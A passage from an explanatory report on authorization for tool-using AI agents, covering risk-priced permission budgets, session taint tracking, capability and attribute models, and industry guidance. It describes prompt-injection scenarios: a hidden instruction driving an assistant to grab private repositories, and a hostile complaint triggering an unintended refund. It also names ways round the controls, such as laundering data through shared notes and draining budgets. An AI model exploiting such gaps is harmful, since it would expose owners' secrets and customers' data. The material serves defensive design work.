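The multiplier applies to every extra permission the agent holds, so adding one can increase the units the others use. Suppose a coding assistant has read public bug reports, which are untrusted input. Permission to read the code in that public repository uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write there adds a second property, which raises the multiplier to 3, so the two permissions together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

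Repeated requests also carry a surcharge. In the worked example from Parkinson and colleagues, each earlier request adds as much as 25% to the basic charge for the next, and this surcharge halves every 30 minutes. To fix a failed build, the assistant reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then holds both permissions for another six minutes at 14 units a minute, including the surcharge. This uses 93 units in total. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

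The agent sees these prices before it chooses a tool, and it can spend less by returning a permission early. The JASON report proposed pricing access by risk for American intelligence staff in 2004. Some later schemes relied on people saving their budget to avoid an audit, but an agent has no fear of audits, so the issuer has to enforce the budget. Whether agents would respond to the prices is unknown. In the earlier test, labelling tools by power and telling models to prefer the weakest helped only partly.

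#### What the budget can and can't stop

Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which a hidden instruction makes the assistant request access to one private repository every minute. The total cost climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the ninth request would exceed the budget. The issuer combines that request and the next 21 into one question for the owner, which is much better than 22 separate prompts. But by then the assistant has access to eight repositories. It keeps access to each one for 11 to 18 minutes and needs only seconds to read a secret. The ceiling, not the budget, stops it from publishing what it read.

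The budget firmly limits how long an agent can hold extra access in total. In the example, it has a capacity of 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so the agent can use at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units in an hour unless the owner approves more. That is enough for at most 15 one-hour read permissions. Parkinson and colleagues recommend banning irreversible actions, or requiring approval for each one, because a limit on time doesn't limit the harm.

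A busy support desk could use up its budget even without an attack. Suppose the shop uses the same settings and its agent needs a two-minute refund permission every six minutes. The agent has read a complaint and is about to change something, so the session has two of the three properties, assuming order details don't count as sensitive. The first refund uses 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 units. Surcharges eventually raise this to about 48, but the budget refills by only 30 units between refunds. The issuer grants a request only if the budget could cover it for ten minutes, so after about three hours it would start sending ordinary refunds to the owner.

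Parkinson and colleagues expect agents to need some permissions constantly. Their system would suggest adding these to the baseline, and the owner would decide. For the shop, this would put the refund permission back in a standing role. Elastic least privilege therefore helps most when an agent's tasks vary, and Cornejo also recommended per-task access for such agents in the February talk.

Nobody has evaluated the proposal beyond this simulation, whose settings are only illustrative. The proposal's guarantees depend on each resource being labeled correctly and on the agent reaching resources only through the issuer. An attacker could drain the budget to stop legitimate work, or use the prices to find out which resources hold sensitive data.

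### Why a session has to remember what it has read

As described in the section on roles, a session counts as holding private data until someone discards its context, even after the permission to read has ended. Otherwise, an agent could read a private file, give back the permission, then publish the contents. The same rule applies to the other two dangerous properties. Only the issuer can start a session, which it does when the owner sets a task, so the agent can't clear its record by asking for a new session. Helper agents inherit the record.

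This is simpler than labelling every piece of text, but cruder. A session that has read one harmless line from a customer's record faces the same restrictions as one that has read the whole record.

The method also assumes that a session leaves nothing behind, which isn't true if agents share notes. Suppose the support agent reads a customer's record, writes a summary in the shared notes and ends its session. A new session then reads the summary. Unless the shop labels the notes as sensitive, the new session has no history of reading sensitive data and can send the summary to anyone. If it does, the restrictions apply to every session that reads the notes, including one that reads them only to check when a parcel will arrive.

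The Coalition for Secure AI suggests a similar rule that marks an agent as "tainted" after it handles sensitive data and bars it from external services until the mark is cleared. For the shop's agent, the safest way to clear the mark would be to discard the context, but the agent would then forget the complaint.

### Alternatives to roles

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also considers three other ways to decide on access. It concludes that none of them is enough alone.

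Attribute-based control uses facts about the user, the agent, the resource and the circumstances. The shop could allow a refund if the order is less than 30 days old and cost under £100, a rule that would be awkward to write with roles. But the shop can't always trust the facts it uses. The date and price come from the order database, but the purpose of the request may come from the agent. If it does, the system has to either refuse many legitimate requests or rely on the model it is supposed to control.

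Relationship-based control grants access based on the connection between a person and a resource. It suits the rule that customers may see only their own orders, which a "customer" role couldn't express. But a relationship doesn't show whether a series of steps still serves the approved purpose. For example, the customer owns order 4417 whether the agent reads it to arrange a refund or to add her to a marketing list.

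In capability-based control, which Hardy proposed for the confused compiler, one object both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. This works well for helper agents, since the support agent can give them a narrower capability than its own. However, a capability for a whole email service gives an agent as much freedom as a broad role does. In the strictest version, a program can act only through the references it holds, and *Authorization Architectures* says this prevents confused deputies from arising. That claim seems too strong for a language model, since an agent with capabilities to refund two open complaints could still follow a hidden instruction in one and refund the other.

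The survey recommends a mixture, and the three-way intersection can already be one. The user's rights can come from relationships and the agent's from a role, while a grant for a single order works much like a capability. Attributes such as the price can set further conditions. The mixture adds complexity, though. If four kinds of rule can each block a refund, an employee may struggle to find out which one did.

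Even combining roles with just-in-time permissions may not control what an agent works out from the information it is allowed to read. For example, if the support agent can read both addresses and delivery instructions, it could work out which homes are empty because the customers are on holiday. *Authorization Architectures* lists limits on combined information among the main unsolved problems.

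### What current guidance recommends

Recent guidance mostly supports the layered design. In July 2026, Microsoft recommended giving each agent a stable identity, a named owner and a minimal role, with temporary permissions for work that requires more. The agent should return to its minimal role automatically when that work ends. Microsoft also advises building roles around small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, and checking what roles that seem reasonable on their own allow when combined. It recommends that every downstream service check permissions again on each call.

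In its March 2026 guidance, the Coalition for Secure AI goes further and recommends that agents have no standing privileges. But it also requires every agent to have its own baseline permissions, so in practice it differs from Microsoft mainly in calling for even routine credentials to be short-lived. An agent should keep one identity throughout its life, and each running copy should also have its own. The Coalition reserves its strictest controls for capable agents that handle payments or personal data. The shop's support agent handles both, so it would need task-scoped credentials, continuous checks and human approval for its riskiest actions.

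Microsoft and the Coalition for Secure AI disagree about shared accounts. Microsoft warns that agents with shared secrets can't be held separately accountable. The Coalition also tells companies to eliminate shared accounts, but one of its own patterns allows cooperating agents to share a service account. At the shop, a shared account would make it hard to tell whether the support agent or the accounts agent wrote a false note.

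OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, includes identity and privilege abuse in its top ten risks for agents. Two security companies draw similar lessons from the list. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* recommends short-lived credentials for each task, a check on every action, and signed statements of what the agent intends to do. Auth0 recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived tokens limited to the task. Both companies sell products for this, but their advice matches Microsoft's on the main points.

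In NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or change with its task, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session description. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and still invites more, but NIST has not yet published the planned practice guide. NIST has also proposed single-agent and multi-agent systems as subjects for a separate series of security controls.

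There is less guidance on other companies' agents. Booth and colleagues leave untrusted external agents out of the first stage of NIST's project. The Coalition for Secure AI would require such agents to present short-lived, verifiable credentials and would restrict them by default, for example to read-only access. Microsoft tells companies to set up narrow roles and full logs before they expand to agents that work across organisations.

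The Coalition for Secure AI chooses between roles and just-in-time access based on the agent's abilities and the sensitivity of what it can reach, while Microsoft chooses based on whether the work requires more access than the baseline. Neither bases this choice on whether the agent shares its internal state.

### Four cases

The shop would need both a role and a task grant whether or not its agent shares state. Sharing state mainly changes how the shop must control information, and working with another company changes who sets and enforces the limits. In the table, the partner within the company is the shop's accounts agent, and the partner outside it is the courier's agent.

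| Case | Role | Task grant | Control on information | Main remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed state, one organisation | A narrow support role with no access to payroll | One customer's record and one refund, for a few minutes | A new context for each ticket, and email only to that customer | A customer lies, or a hostile ticket misuses access that the task really needs |
| Shared state, one organisation | Separate support and accounts roles, with a standing list of who may read the notes | Access to the notes for one complaint at a time | Labels that show who may read each entry and where it came from | The accounts agent trusts a false entry |
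| Closed state, several organisations | A "retail partner" role that the courier defines | Permission to redirect one parcel, which the courier checks against the sender | Messages with fixed fields and no free text | The shop can't see what the courier's agent keeps, and a withdrawn permission may work for several more minutes |
| Shared state, several organisations | An outside-reader role with no access to customer records | Permission to read one complaint's delivery details until the parcel arrives | A separate store that holds only the fields the courier needs | The courier keeps a copy that the shop can't delete |
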